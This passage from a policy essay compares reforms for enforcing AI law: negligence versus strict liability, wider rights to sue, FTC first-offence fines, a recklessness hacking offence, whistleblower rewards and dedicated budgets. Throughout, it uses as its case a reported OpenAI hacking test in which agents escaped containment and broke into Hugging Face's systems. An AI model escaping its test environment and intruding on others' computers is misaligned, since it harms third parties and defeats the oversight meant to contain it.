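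NetChoice does not ask for more funding for the agencies it names, and it presents its position as an alternative to "bigger government". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress in September 2025 to limit state AI laws. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists his suggestions, including a general moratorium on state AI rules and a federal working group to coordinate policy. It mentions no request for more enforcement staff, but it only briefly summarizes his testimony, so he may well support more staff.

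A moratorium on AI-specific rules would let states keep their general consumer laws, but it could stop them from creating reporting duties that would help them discover wrongdoing.

Supporters of new rules can be equally vague about funding. In its letter, Public Citizen asks for binding standards and independent oversight but doesn't say how to pay for either.

### When new law follows from weak enforcement

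Weak enforcement justifies a new law where existing law has a gap. More staff would not let the FTC fine a first offender under Section 5 alone, or let prosecutors convict a company of an intrusion that nobody intended. The new law should address that specific gap. For example, the hacking statute's failure to cover reckless access is a reason to change the liability rules, but not by itself a reason to license AI models.

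When enforcers lack capacity, a new law helps only if it makes cases cheaper or brings in money. A rule that hacking tests must have no internet connection would be easy to check, because an inspector could look at the network settings, whereas a rule that tests must be "reasonably safe" might require months of expert evidence. Reporting duties can save investigators time, but they also create paperwork. If an agency of 40 people received 2,000 incident reports a year, each employee would have about one to read every week, on top of their other work.

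Of the causes of weak enforcement, a lack of will is the hardest to fix by legislation. Prosecutors had a usable law against Uber but offered the company an agreement, and they could have done the same under a stricter law. An administration that doesn't want to burden AI companies could likewise interpret a new statute narrowly, appoint people who dislike it, or leave posts empty.

The exception is a law that changes who can enforce the rules. If Congress let state attorneys general and injured companies enforce a federal AI law, the president could no longer stop enforcement by replacing one official. The EU made a similar change when it gave the Commission, rather than each company's home regulator, power over the largest AI models. A federal law that overrode state rules could make enforcement easier to stop, even if its standards were stricter, because it would leave only one enforcer.

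A new law may also change behaviour before anyone enforces it, as the GDPR did, but the change is unlikely to last if companies don't expect anyone to check.

### Options short of a new regulator

Several reforms would repair particular weaknesses without creating a full licensing system.

| Reform | Main weakness it addresses | Could it have applied to the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider rights to sue | Lack of will | Yes, but only if the victim wanted to sue |
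| Strict liability for catastrophes | Gap in the law | No, the harm was far too small |
| Negligence with an easier standard of proof | Gap in the law | Probably |
| Fines for a first violation of Section 5 | Gap in the law | Only if OpenAI misled consumers or injured them substantially |
| A hacking offence based on recklessness | Gap in the law | Possibly |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Lack of information | Possibly, because staff saw agents escape in May and June |
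| A dedicated enforcement budget | Lack of capacity | Only if the enforcer also had a usable law |

#### Strict liability or negligence

A negligence rule makes a company pay for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Shavell shows that either rule can lead companies to take the right precautions, but negligence requires the court to work out what those precautions were, which would be difficult for an experimental AI system.

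Negligence law also does little to limit how often a company does something risky. Suppose that even a careful hacking test has a one in 20,000 chance of causing a break-in that costs the victim $2 million. Each test then does $100 of expected harm. A developer that pays only when it is careless can ignore that $100, so it would run tests that are worth just $50 to it. Strict liability would discourage those tests by making the developer pay for the harm even when it was careful.

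Law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk. In an AI case, a court would probably look at particular precautions and not at the decision to build the system.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because strict liability ignores benefits to other people. A model that finds software flaws may help thousands of companies defend themselves and a few criminals attack. If the developer must pay for all the attacks but earns little from the defence, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raised their insurance costs by more than the extra safety was worth.

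Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury find against a developer just because its model did something that would be a serious crime if a person had done it. The victim wouldn't have to identify the precaution that failed. This rule fits the Hugging Face attack well, since OpenAI knows exactly how its test worked and Hugging Face doesn't. It would probably be the best first reform, because companies would have to pay for careless tests but not for every accident.

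The main obstacle to strict liability in today's courts is that judges reserve it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Keith Porcaro of Duke University's law school argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that they should treat advanced AI the same way. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not data theft. Courts also usually require the activity to be uncommon, and AI may soon be common. Shavell criticises that requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), and a legislature could remove it.

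The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes. It would apply if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage. Victims and attorneys general could both sue. The high threshold protects developers from lawsuits over minor accidents, but it also limits strict liability to the cases where developers are least likely to be able to pay.

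Two proposals address that problem. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. But courts would have to estimate that risk. If a test had a one in a million chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the extra damages would be $1 million. If the chance was one in 10,000, they would be $100 million, and no court could tell which was right. The other proposal, published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make the leading AI companies share the liability that a bankrupt one couldn't pay, modeled on the American system in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of a failed one. This would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, but careful companies would sometimes have to pay for reckless ones.

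#### Wider rights to sue

Private lawsuits are the most direct remedy when the government is unwilling to enforce the law. Congress could start by repealing the rule that bars CFAA claims over negligently designed software. But Shavell points out that victims sue for their own benefit, so they may sue more or less often than is good for society. California had too many private suits under its Unfair Competition Law before it restricted them. Hugging Face's decision not to sue OpenAI may be an example of suing too rarely. Attorneys general therefore need the power to sue as well.

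#### Fines for a first violation

Congress could let the FTC seek fines the first time a company breaks Section 5. The vagueness of "unfair" would still be a problem, as the split vote over Rytr showed. To address that, Congress could limit first-time fines to deception, or to cases where a company knew or should have known that its conduct was illegal, which is similar to the test Amazon faced over Prime.

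#### Amending the hacking statute

A new offence of recklessly releasing a program that breaks into other people's computers would cover the worst failures of containment. It could also frighten security researchers, many of whom scan the internet for vulnerable machines knowing that a scan will occasionally go further than they intended. A prosecutor could call that reckless. Congress would need to put the Justice Department's protection for good-faith researchers into the statute and require serious damage before prosecutors could charge anyone.

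The offence might also lead to charges against the wrong people. A prosecutor might find it easier to charge the OpenAI employees who saw no need to stop a suspicious test in June than an executive who never saw the alert, and the company could still negotiate an agreement. A large civil fine on the company would avoid that outcome and require less proof.

#### Whistleblowers and budgets

Insiders can tell enforcers what a subpoena might miss. But legal protection like SB 53's may not be enough to persuade someone to report if they would lose a valuable job and shares in the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar programme for AI could pay at least $10 million for a tip that led to a $100 million fine. It would also attract weak tips, so the agency would need staff to sort them.

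A dedicated budget could pay for that staff, but it can't make an agency act. Congress funded the CFPB through the Federal Reserve so that the bureau wouldn't depend on yearly spending bills. The CFPB still froze its cases in February 2025, after the president installed new leadership.

An industry-funded body might be harder for a president to shut down. According to Kahn and Forlini, the White House was reviewing a proposal in July 2026 for an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers' fees fund the authority, which can fine or expel its members. An AI version could afford good engineers, but it would depend on money from the companies it was supposed to discipline. A public agency would need to review its decisions, as the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the authority's.
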